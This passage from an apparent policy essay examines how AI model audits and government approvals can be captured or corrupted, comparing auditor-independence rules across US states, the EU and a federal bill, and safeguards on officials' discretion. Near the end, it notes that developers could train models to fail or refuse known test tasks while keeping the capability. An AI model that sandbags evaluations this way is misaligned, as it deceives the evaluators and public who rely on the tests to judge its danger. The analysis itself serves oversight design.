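That last rule prevents a bonus for a clean report. It does not change *F*, the value of the client's future fees, because a developer can pay a strict auditor in full and hire someone else next year. The ban on financial interests also has gaps, since the Act does not define the term. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, but it could audit Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. It is less clear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Faculty. The Act sets no cooling-off period in either direction. The auditor must list the staff who worked on the audit and their conflicts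 of interest, but the evidence for disclosure is less encouraging than for the other rules.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer decides much of what it promises in the framework. A developer that promised one cyber test before each release, and ran it, might pass even if a good evaluator would want twenty.

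Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can make them read the materials on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can also ask to see the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that copy too, so the state has no clear right under the Act to check what was removed.

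A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though ordinary fraud law would still apply. It also doesn't address a developer dismissing an auditor who is about to report problems. American listed companies must tell investors when they change auditors and describe any recent disagreements with the departing auditor. A similar rule for AI developers would require them to disclose a switch like the one Vale made before its dam collapsed.

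### California: detailed rules for audits that nobody has to have

Two California laws followed on 9 September. The first creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which sets four main limits on ties:

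- The auditor can't have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count by itself.
- It can't audit anything it designed, built or ran for the client.
- Individual auditors can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
- The auditor can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while employed by the client in the previous 12 months.

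The third limit would have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if that assessment had been a covered audit. But an auditor can accept a client's job offer the day after the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill banned such moves for 12 months, but California legislators dropped that ban while keeping a cooling-off period for people who leave a developer to become auditors. The evidence that credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers concerns the kind of move that the dropped ban covered.

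The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. Other auditors can lose their registration, after notice and a chance to fix the problem, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general.

A registered auditor must also tell the client what it could not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. This information would help outside readers too, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report.

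The second law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to judge developers' safety. Under the final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them by January 2028. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the result doesn't affect the payment. Its operations and management must be independent of that company. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology, but they would also help write the criteria for their employers' future examiners.

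*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments. But the law expressly does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit.

The enacted law also gives developers less reason to shop for a lenient certificate than an earlier version would have. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the earlier version required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. If a developer faced a 5% chance of losing a $2bn lawsuit and a certificate halved that chance, the certificate would be worth $50m to the developer even if it was wrong. Under the enacted law, a court may consider an audit relevant, but the audit doesn't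 settle the case.

Illinois requires audits but does little to regulate auditors' ties to the companies they audit. California addresses those ties in much more detail, but it does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. California's auditor register probably won't cover the Illinois audits, because "state law" in AB 1405 appears to mean California law.

### Three kinds of outside examiner in the EU

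Under the EU AI Act, private certifiers called notified bodies examine some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric tools, before they go on sale. TÜV Rheinland had the same role for PIP's breast implants under medical device rules. Notified bodies do not approve frontier models as such, but the rules on their independence are the most developed in AI law.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop, market or use the systems they judge. The body also may not do work that might compromise its judgement, particularly consultancy.

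The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, but it must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one. A body that refuses a certificate must tell the others. These rules make it much harder for a provider to hide a refusal and try elsewhere. National authorities designate and monitor notified bodies and can withdraw their status. A body that breaks the independence rules can also be fined up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover.

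Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. These experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The developer therefore neither chooses nor employs its examiner. The Act sets no fixed cooling-off period, so the Commission has to judge whether someone who left an AI lab last year is independent.

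The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers more control. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, and they choose these evaluators themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as another that has already met the code's standards, or if a proper search finds nobody suitable. The developer first judges whether either exception applies, although the AI Office can question that judgement.

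### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the bill could join a package ready for a floor vote in December. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It could therefore displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

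The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers, those with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending over three years, to hire an auditor for annual audits under clauses very similar to those in Illinois. Very large developers, those with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their risk management was good enough.

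"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, which is close to comparing *pH* with (1 − *p*)*B*. An IVO would have to judge the danger itself, which is far more useful than checking whether a developer kept its promises. But the IVO would also have far more room to be generous, since much of the information about a model's benefits comes from the company selling it.

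An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report its sources of funding. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to record the faults they find, but it might also encourage them to recommend so many changes that, whatever later went wrong, one of them would have addressed it.

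The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) summarises the bill's civil penalties as up to $1m per violation per day, in the part on developers' own reporting duties. The main threat to an IVO is losing its licence.

### The rules side by side

| Law or proposal | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Barred ties | Cooling-off | Who inspects the auditor | Who sees the report | Penalty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
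| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Financial interest either way; pay tied to results | None | Nobody | Public and state officials, with redactions | None in the Act |
| California AB 1405 | Normally the client | Normally the client | Relationships likely to impair independence; auditing own work; job talks during the audit | 12 months for some former employees of the client | State agency, after a complaint; accountancy board for accountants | Client | Removal from register; referral for enforcement |
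| California SB 813 | Client, if it wants an IVO | Client | Operational or management dependence; pay tied to results | None stated | State agency | Client; officials get a yearly account of methods and funding | Loss of designation |
| EU notified bodies | Provider, from an approved list | Provider | Ties to provider or competitors; design work; conflicting consultancy | None in the AI Act | National authority | Provider; authorities can obtain documents | Loss of status; fine up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
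| EU experts under Article 92 | Commission | Presumably the Commission | Dependence on any AI provider | None in the AI Act | Commission | Commission | None specific in the AI Act |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Not fixed | Dependence on the developer | None stated | Nobody regularly | Developer; AI Office, through the developer's report | None in the code |
| FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Ties to the AI industry, under rules yet to come | No fixed period in the licensing provisions | Commerce Department | Commerce Department; states that opt in | Loss of licence |

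None of these schemes assigns auditors at random, pays them from a pool, repeats a sample of their tests or limits how many years an auditor can keep the same client. Some evidence from Italy supports such a time limit.

Inspection of auditors by a public body has the next best evidence that it works, and the EU's notified body system and the FRONTIER Act come closest to it. California's agency investigates complaints, which is weaker because a developer with a lenient auditor has no reason to complain and the public may not have seen the audit report. The most common protections are bans on certain ties between auditors and developers and on pay that depends on the audit's results. These bans are sensible and easy to adopt, but auditors still have an incentive to please the developer so that they are hired again.

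The Illinois Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. Legislators could extend that charge to pay for second inspections of a few audits each year, but they would also have to give the agency the power to order those inspections.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield has developed the main argument for private verifiers, in a proposal she calls "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check compliance. The government would check the regulators' results and revoke the licences of those that do badly.

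Supporters think private regulators could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, says the FRONTIER Act would let competing verifiers improve their methods without writing a single test into law. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), objects that in current versions of the independent verification model, the developer typically chooses and pays the verifier, so a verifier known for high standards may lose business to a more lenient one. The essay says SB 813 failed, but California has since enacted a version of the bill, and the objection applies to that version too. The essay also describes a pilot in Connecticut, where the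 state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

Licensing answers this objection only if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones. That is possible when failures are common. For example, officials would soon notice if one verifier's clients suffered three times as many data leaks as another's. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go years without one among its clients.

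The government might also hesitate to use its main penalty, revoking a verifier's licence. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four very large accounting firms remained. When prosecutors settled a criminal case against KPMG over tax shelters in 2005, many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another. If only three organisations could assess frontier models, revoking one licence might leave several developers without a verifier. If developers had already captured the verifiers by choosing among them, this shortage could let the verifiers capture the licensing office too.

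### Insurance

The LawAI essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. A developer would pay a premium to an insurer, which would assess the risk or pay somebody else to do so. If a model caused harm for which the developer was liable, the insurer would pay, up to the limit of the policy, so an insurer that believed a flattering assessment would lose its own money. In the inequality, *L* would include the claim as well as the damage to the assessor's reputation.

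The developer would still choose its insurer, and would presumably prefer a cheap policy with few intrusive conditions. Competition can make this worse when nobody knows the true risk, because even if every insurer estimates it honestly, the lowest quote will tend to come from one that has underestimated it.

Insurers can price house fires well because thousands happen every year, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Suppose that each of six developers has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a $10bn loss, but an insurer believes the chance is 1 in 500. It would charge each developer about $20m a year to cover expected losses, when the right figure is $200m. There is about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) that none of the six would cause such a loss in ten years, and the insurer would then seem well run despite having undercharged tenfold for a decade.

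An insurer also can't lose more than it owns. If it has $2bn of capital, the 1 in 50 chance of a $10bn loss costs it at most $40m a year on average, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest. Regulators normally limit this problem by making insurers hold capital or buy reinsurance, but the regulators also have to estimate the risk. Policy limits create a similar problem, because an insurer whose policy has a $1bn limit has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1bn or $100bn.

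Other industries have faced this problem. Private insurers were unwilling to cover the full cost of a nuclear accident in the 1950s, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability. American nuclear operators now buy about $500m of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute, which brings the total cover to roughly $16bn. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, so in 2002 Congress agreed to share their losses from it.

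So insurers could probably price frequent, moderate harms, such as fraud or leaks of customer data, once they had a few years of claims. For catastrophes, they would depend on the same uncertain expert judgement as any auditor, though they might choose their experts more carefully. A shared layer like the nuclear one could help. If six developers had to cover $10bn of each other's losses, one company's disaster would cost each of the other five $2bn, so each would want to know how the others tested their models. But they might also use safety as an excuse to keep a newcomer out.

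Insurance works through liability, so an insurer pays nothing for a cyberattack that nobody can link to a model, and it gains little from checking for that danger. Developers and insurers would also share an interest in lobbying for low compulsory insurance limits and a generous government guarantee, and would most want to capture the officials who set those limits.

### A common assessment fund

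In the simplest version of the pooled funding that Anthropic has suggested, a public body charges each frontier developer a fee based on its size, chooses the developer's auditor and pays the auditor directly. The developer therefore cannot withhold the auditor's pay. American listed companies already pay a compulsory fee of this kind to fund the PCAOB, although they still choose and pay their own auditors.

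A fund does little good if developers still choose their auditors, and even the right to reject one auditor gives them some influence. Suppose five auditors are qualified and an audit brings $2m of profit a year. If a developer chooses freely, an auditor that expected to keep the work loses $2m a year by displeasing it. If the fund instead assigns auditors at random but lets the developer reject one of the five, the rejected auditor loses a 25% chance of the work, worth $0.5m a year, so the pressure to please the developer falls by three-quarters. But if all six developers reject the same strict auditor, it gets no work. Developers should therefore have to give a specific reason for rejecting an auditor, such as a conflict of interest, and someone else should decide whether the reason is good.

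The fund's managers would be the new target for capture. Captured managers could leave strict auditors off the list of qualified auditors, or define the audit so narrowly that strictness made no difference. Contributions would also have to be compulsory, because if a developer could stop paying after a bad report, the fund would depend on developers much as auditors do now.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

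Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA collects fees from brokers, writes rules for them, examines them with its own staff, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Brokers cannot choose a more lenient examiner. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules.

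An AI version could pay salaries closer to those at the laboratories, which government testers can't match. It would also keep its expertise in one place.

An AI body would depend heavily on each member because it would have so few. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can usually anger one without risking much of its income. If an AI body had only six, each would provide on average a sixth of its income. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator funded by fees from the banks it supervised, failed to correct problems at a bank that provided a smaller share than that. Washington Mutual, its largest source of fees, supplied between 12% and 15% of its revenue. A Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that the office had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008 without forcing it to improve its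 lending. The bank failed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

In 2009, a special committee of FINRA's board found that staff had received warnings about the investments behind Allen Stanford's $7bn fraud years before it collapsed. The staff had not investigated properly, partly because they doubted that FINRA had authority over those investments. That looks more like excessive caution than capture, but an AI body would face similar arguments about its remit, for example over models that a company uses only internally.

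The largest developers would be the most likely to capture such a body. They could do it by paying its fees, holding seats on its board or supplying most of its staff. They might prefer strict rules that small competitors could not afford to follow over weak rules that embarrassed everybody. An outside majority on the board and a government agency with power over the rules would help prevent capture, as long as the agency had enough experts to disagree with the industry.

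### Testing by public bodies

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes to work out who should examine advanced AI. It recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Its reasons were the size of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. It suggested that private firms could do governance audits, security audits and tests that need only ordinary access to the model, under public supervision.

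In this design, taxpayers fund an agency, the agency decides which models to examine, and salaried staff run the tests. The developer cannot dismiss the staff or offer the work to someone cheaper. A government could also recover the cost from developers through a compulsory charge, as long as the charge did not depend on the agency's findings.

Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees, as nuclear safety and medicines regulators do. The Commission's evaluation unit started with 36, which is probably too few to work without the industry's help. A public tester would also need a legal right of access to models. Without one, it could lose access overnight, as Britain's institute did.

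Public funding also gives politicians power over the auditor. They can cut its budget, remove its director or privately ask for particular findings, and developers can lobby them to do so. A government that sees its AI developers as assets in a race with China may also want their models approved.

Stein and colleagues' division of labour, in which public bodies run the safety-critical tests and private firms run the rest, also requires someone to decide which tests are safety-critical. A developer that could get a test moved to the private list would again be choosing its own auditor.

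## Limits on an official's discretion

An official can ignore an auditor's honest opinion of an AI model, so a separate set of rules limits what the official may do. Some of these rules narrow the choices an official can make, while others make abuse less profitable or easier to discover.

### Published criteria and written reasons

If a published rule settles whether to restrict a model, an individual official has little to offer in exchange for a bribe, but the rule has to be specific. The published criteria for American tariff exemptions were too vague to prevent apparent favouritism. A rule requiring officials to restrict any model that completes more than 60 of 200 set hacking tasks would leave them much less discretion.

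Under a specific rule, somebody who wanted to clear a dangerous model would have to corrupt the testers rather than the official, and the testers produce logs that others can check. But the rule will sometimes give the wrong result, and the official will know it. For example, a rule that counts completed tasks might block a harmless model that completes 61 easy ones and approve a model that completes only 40 but finds a way into power stations.

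An official who must give written reasons is still free to decide, but others can compare those reasons with the evidence and with earlier decisions. The Cato Institute argues that under a vetting system set up by Congress, officials would have to publish their reasons for restricting a model and let industry and scientists challenge them. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the faults it found. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of its decision letters, according to the drug safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

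An official's stated reasons for a decision may not be the real ones. Al-Faruque (2025), in *This Week at FDA*, relayed a report by Endpoints News that the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, had lobbied for a refusal letter to KalVista Pharmaceuticals over its drug for a rare disease. The claim is unproven, and the FDA approved the drug in July 2025. But if the letter had gone out, it would presumably have discussed the drug without mentioning Makary's lobbying. So a useful record also has to include what the staff recommended and who overruled them.

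### Deadlines

An official who can delay a decision indefinitely can sell a faster one, as Charles Chang did at the FDA's generic drugs division. Deadlines limit this. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge fees to companies applying for new drug approvals, and in return the agency promised faster decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency aimed to decide 90% of ordinary applications within 10 months and to decide on the most important drugs within six.

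The faster reviews may have made approvals less safe. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues published a study of drugs approved since the deadlines began. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later got the FDA's most serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The FDA added that it had recently authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary.

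Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that some were missing from the FDA's own records too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11), according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. If the study had wrongly counted five of the 13, the first rate would fall to about 9%, which is why the two sides argued over individual drugs.

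In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues revisited the question with data from a longer period. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suspected that deadlines most harmed the final stages of review, when staff should be settling the warnings on the label. Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the study contained errors and ignored other obvious explanations, and that the link between deadlines and safety problems was not statistically significant once they corrected for both. For example, a difficult drug might both take the full 10 months to review and be more likely to cause trouble later.

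Officials also rush to meet deadlines that nobody has imposed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64% of their drug approvals in December, when an even spread would give about 8.5%. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects. This makes Carpenter's explanation more believable, because drugs don't become harder to judge at the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or putting some of those from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review. Carpenter preferred hiring more reviewers and relying less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times.

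Reviewers of an AI model would have far less time than reviewers of a drug. With a 30-day limit, a developer could use up several days by answering questions slowly, so the rules would have to define when the clock stops. But if an official could stop the clock by asking another question, the official could again delay the decision.

### What happens when a deadline passes

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the official misses it. Automatic clearance, as in the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, lets a friendly official help a developer by doing nothing, while automatic refusal would let an unfriendly official harm a developer the same way. The better default depends on how many of the models still under review at the deadline are dangerous and how much harm they could do. These models are probably riskier than average because the hard cases take longest.

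According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, people affected by a delay can sue to make an agency take an action that the law requires, but courts dismiss the suit if Congress left the matter to the agency's discretion. A developer waiting for the American AI review would probably lose such a suit because no statute requires a decision.

### Licences for speech

American courts are much stricter about delay and discretion when a licence concerns speech. Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that they would have passed it, but convicted him anyway. The ruling in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) overturned his conviction and set three conditions for licensing films:

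- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a licence or go to court.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Under Maryland's scheme the exhibitor had to sue, and the film stayed banned in the meantime. In one case the first court ruling had taken four months. The justices noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the censors in every reported case, but few exhibitors would fight for years over a single film. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago scheme that took 50 to 57 days before a case went to court.

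Courts can strike down a licensing rule on the same principle before anyone has applied for a licence. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on the pavement, on any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The publisher of the Plain Dealer sued without applying for a permit. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled four to three that the mayor's discretion was unconstitutional.

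The majority didn't need proof that the mayor had abused his power. A newspaper that depended on street sales might endorse him, or stop criticising him, because it needed a permit. If he refused one out of spite, he could later invent a respectable reason that a court would find hard to disprove. The mayor had to give reasons, and the city said courts could review them, but the majority thought neither could replace clear standards. Permits also lasted only a year, so a newspaper would always be thinking about its next application. AI developers are in a similar position because they release new models so often.

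The ruling applies only to licences closely connected to expression. The Court contrasted newspapers with coal mines, railways and dairies, which normally have to wait until an official has treated them unfairly before they can sue. A developer would therefore have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is more like publishing a newspaper than opening a mine.

### What the Bernstein case decided

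Lawyers who make that argument usually start with Daniel Bernstein's case. In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued in 1995, and the next year a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech.

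President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive export list in November 1996, but Patel found the new rules unconstitutional too. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority relied on *Freedman* and *Lakewood* because the rules let officials refuse a licence for almost any reason and take as long as they liked to decide.

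The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but people often cite the opinion as if it were still law. The government then relaxed its rules again, the rehearing never took place, and the case ended a few years later without a final appeal ruling, according to the news outlet SAN (2026). Another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

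The case most helps someone who wants to publish a paper or readable code explaining how a model works. It helps less with model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because nobody reads them to learn an idea. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom SAN cites, sees no reason to protect the distribution of weights automatically, and no court has settled the question.

The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI limited who could use models running on the companies' own computers. Customers would not have received the weights anyway. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are speech its users have a right to receive. That argument would be strong if officials held back a model for criticising the president, but weaker if they did so because it could hack into banks. A company that lost access to Anthropic's models has sued over the June directive, but SAN reports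 that its case is about the scope of export control law and does not rely on the First Amendment.

American export control law excludes most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court, so if releasing a model isn't speech, a developer may have no quick way to get a judge to look at the evidence. Congress could write *Freedman*'s three conditions into an AI law even if the Constitution doesn't require them.

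### Choosing who handles the file

An official who assigns files to reviewers can give a favoured company the quickest or most lenient one. Choosing reviewers at random prevents this, provided no one can rig the draw. *Corruption in Customs* (2023), by Cyril Chalendard and colleagues, examined Madagascar's main port, where a computer was supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. Certain inspectors repeatedly received declarations from particular brokers. Those declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. After an outside company took over the assignments, insiders eventually found another way to manipulate them.

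Random assignment also wastes expertise. If only one tester understands attacks on industrial equipment, that tester should probably examine a model that is good at them. An office could choose at random among qualified testers, but having only two would give little protection.

When officials decide jointly, a briber has to corrupt more of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each official has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If two officials must both agree to clear a model, there is a 1% chance that both are corrupt and can sell a wrongful approval, but a 19% chance that at least one is corrupt and can demand money by threatening to refuse. If three officials decide by majority, there is about a 2.8% chance that corrupt officials control the decision, whether to approve or refuse.

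Officials who work together are unlikely to be independent. In a laboratory experiment reported in 2011, the economist Jan Schickora found that pairs of players who had to agree took bribes more often than players deciding alone. A partner can give an official an excuse for taking a bribe as well as act as a check against it. Joint decisions are also slower, and it is harder to blame any one person for them.

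### Shares and later jobs

American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a specific matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or exemption. The FDA also bars many of its employees from owning shares in companies it regulates. A ban is simpler to enforce because nobody has to work out which decisions affect which shares. But it may discourage people in the industry from becoming officials, because they often hold most of their savings in their employer's stock.

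The size of the conflict of interest depends on the company's value as well as the official's holding. An official with $200,000 of shares in a developer worth $1tn would lose about $120 if a delay cost the company $600m. At a developer worth $20bn, the official would lose $6,000. Officials could make much more by trading on a decision before it became public, so a ban should also cover trading in competitors and suppliers, and apply to the official's household.

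Cooling-off periods restrict how officials can earn money after leaving government. Former American officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific case they personally worked on, and senior ones can't lobby their old agency for at least a year. Neither rule stops them from taking a job at the company. Even a one-year ban on taking such a job might do little. If a job at a laboratory would pay an official $300,000 a year more over the next five years, waiting a year reduces the gain from $1.5m to $1.2m. A longer ban would have more effect but would make it harder to hire testers. Studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers have produced conflicting evidence on whether the prospect of a job makes officials softer or tougher on companies.

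### Inspections and the favours they miss

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside American government agencies. Few studies measure how much of this they deter, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere, especially the Indonesian road experiment. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) covered 608 villages, and auditors visited 283 of them. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that the audits reduced losses even though many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt.

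Auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Criminal charges were rare, so the main threats to a village head were public shame and losing the next election. Where an election was due within two years, Olken estimated that audits cut missing spending to about 6%, compared with 19% in audited villages overall. The prospect of a finding seems to have deterred village heads more when they could soon lose their jobs over it.

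The auditors did not check for the hiring of relatives, and in audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had someone working on the project. Olken leaned towards favouritism as the explanation, rather than project leaders wanting workers they could trust during an audit. Officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, and there was no similar increase for people with many other social connections. Similarly, if an inspector general checked only whether testers ran every test on a model, favours might shift to the choice of trusted partners.

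Inviting the public to watch worked less well. Invitations raised attendance at village meetings by about 40%, and some villages also handed out anonymous comment forms. Neither reduced missing money by a statistically significant amount overall. The forms helped when schools distributed them, which stopped village leaders from steering them to their supporters. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that public participation reduced losses in villages without an audit but had no effect in audited villages. People may see less point in complaining when they think the government is already checking.

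Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied the longer-term effect of audits in Brazil, which chose local governments for audit by lottery. They found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, and attributed the reduction mainly to a greater fear of legal punishment.

Officials have less reason to fear an inspector general if the president can remove inspectors who investigate people he wants to protect. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

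### People who report what they see

Colleagues often know where an inspector should look. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, and the SEC exposed 7%. In healthcare, where informants can claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. But 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

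A similar reward would be hard to design for AI approvals because a favour to a developer may not produce any money to recover. Protection from dismissal is more practical, but it is weakest at the NSA, the agency at the centre of the American review. The main federal whistleblower law does not cover NSA staff. They can report to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they can't take a retaliation complaint to the independent board that hears such complaints from most civil servants. An NSA tester who told a journalist that officials had ignored a test result might also be committing a crime.

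### Fixed rules and secret tests

A fixed rule leaves officials little discretion to sell, but developers can prepare for it. Once they know which 200 hacking tasks officials use to decide whether to restrict a model, they can train the model to fail those tasks, or to refuse them while remaining able to do very similar ones. Even if no one cheats, the tasks will become outdated. A test written around last year's software is weak evidence about a model that attacks in a new way, and if changing the test takes a year of public consultation, the rule will always lag behind new models.

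A secret test avoids much of this, but its secrecy also protects officials. Because the public would see only the result, officials could give a favoured company the easy questions, or drop a task after seeing that the company's model had completed it.

Officials could keep the tasks secret and publish the rest, including the pass mark, the subjects covered and the number of attempts a model gets. Before testing, they could also publish a digital fingerprint of the task file. It would reveal nothing about the tasks, but anyone who later saw the file could check that nobody had altered it. After replacing tasks, officials could release the old ones so that outsiders could judge whether those tasks had been fair. The people who write the tasks could still sell them while they are secret.

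An official can influence a test's result by choosing how many times to run it. Suppose a rule restricts any model that completes more than 60 of 200 tasks, and a model completes a quarter of such tasks on average, with each task independent. Its expected score is 50, and the chance that it exceeds 60 by luck is about 4%. An official who wanted to restrict it could quietly run the test five times with fresh tasks and report only the highest score, which would raise the chance to about 20% without falsifying any run. The rule should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and require officials to report all of them.

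Some reasons will have to stay confidential, such as a description of how to get past a model's safeguards. A court can still review them. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind farms near a naval site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, though the government could withhold the classified evidence.

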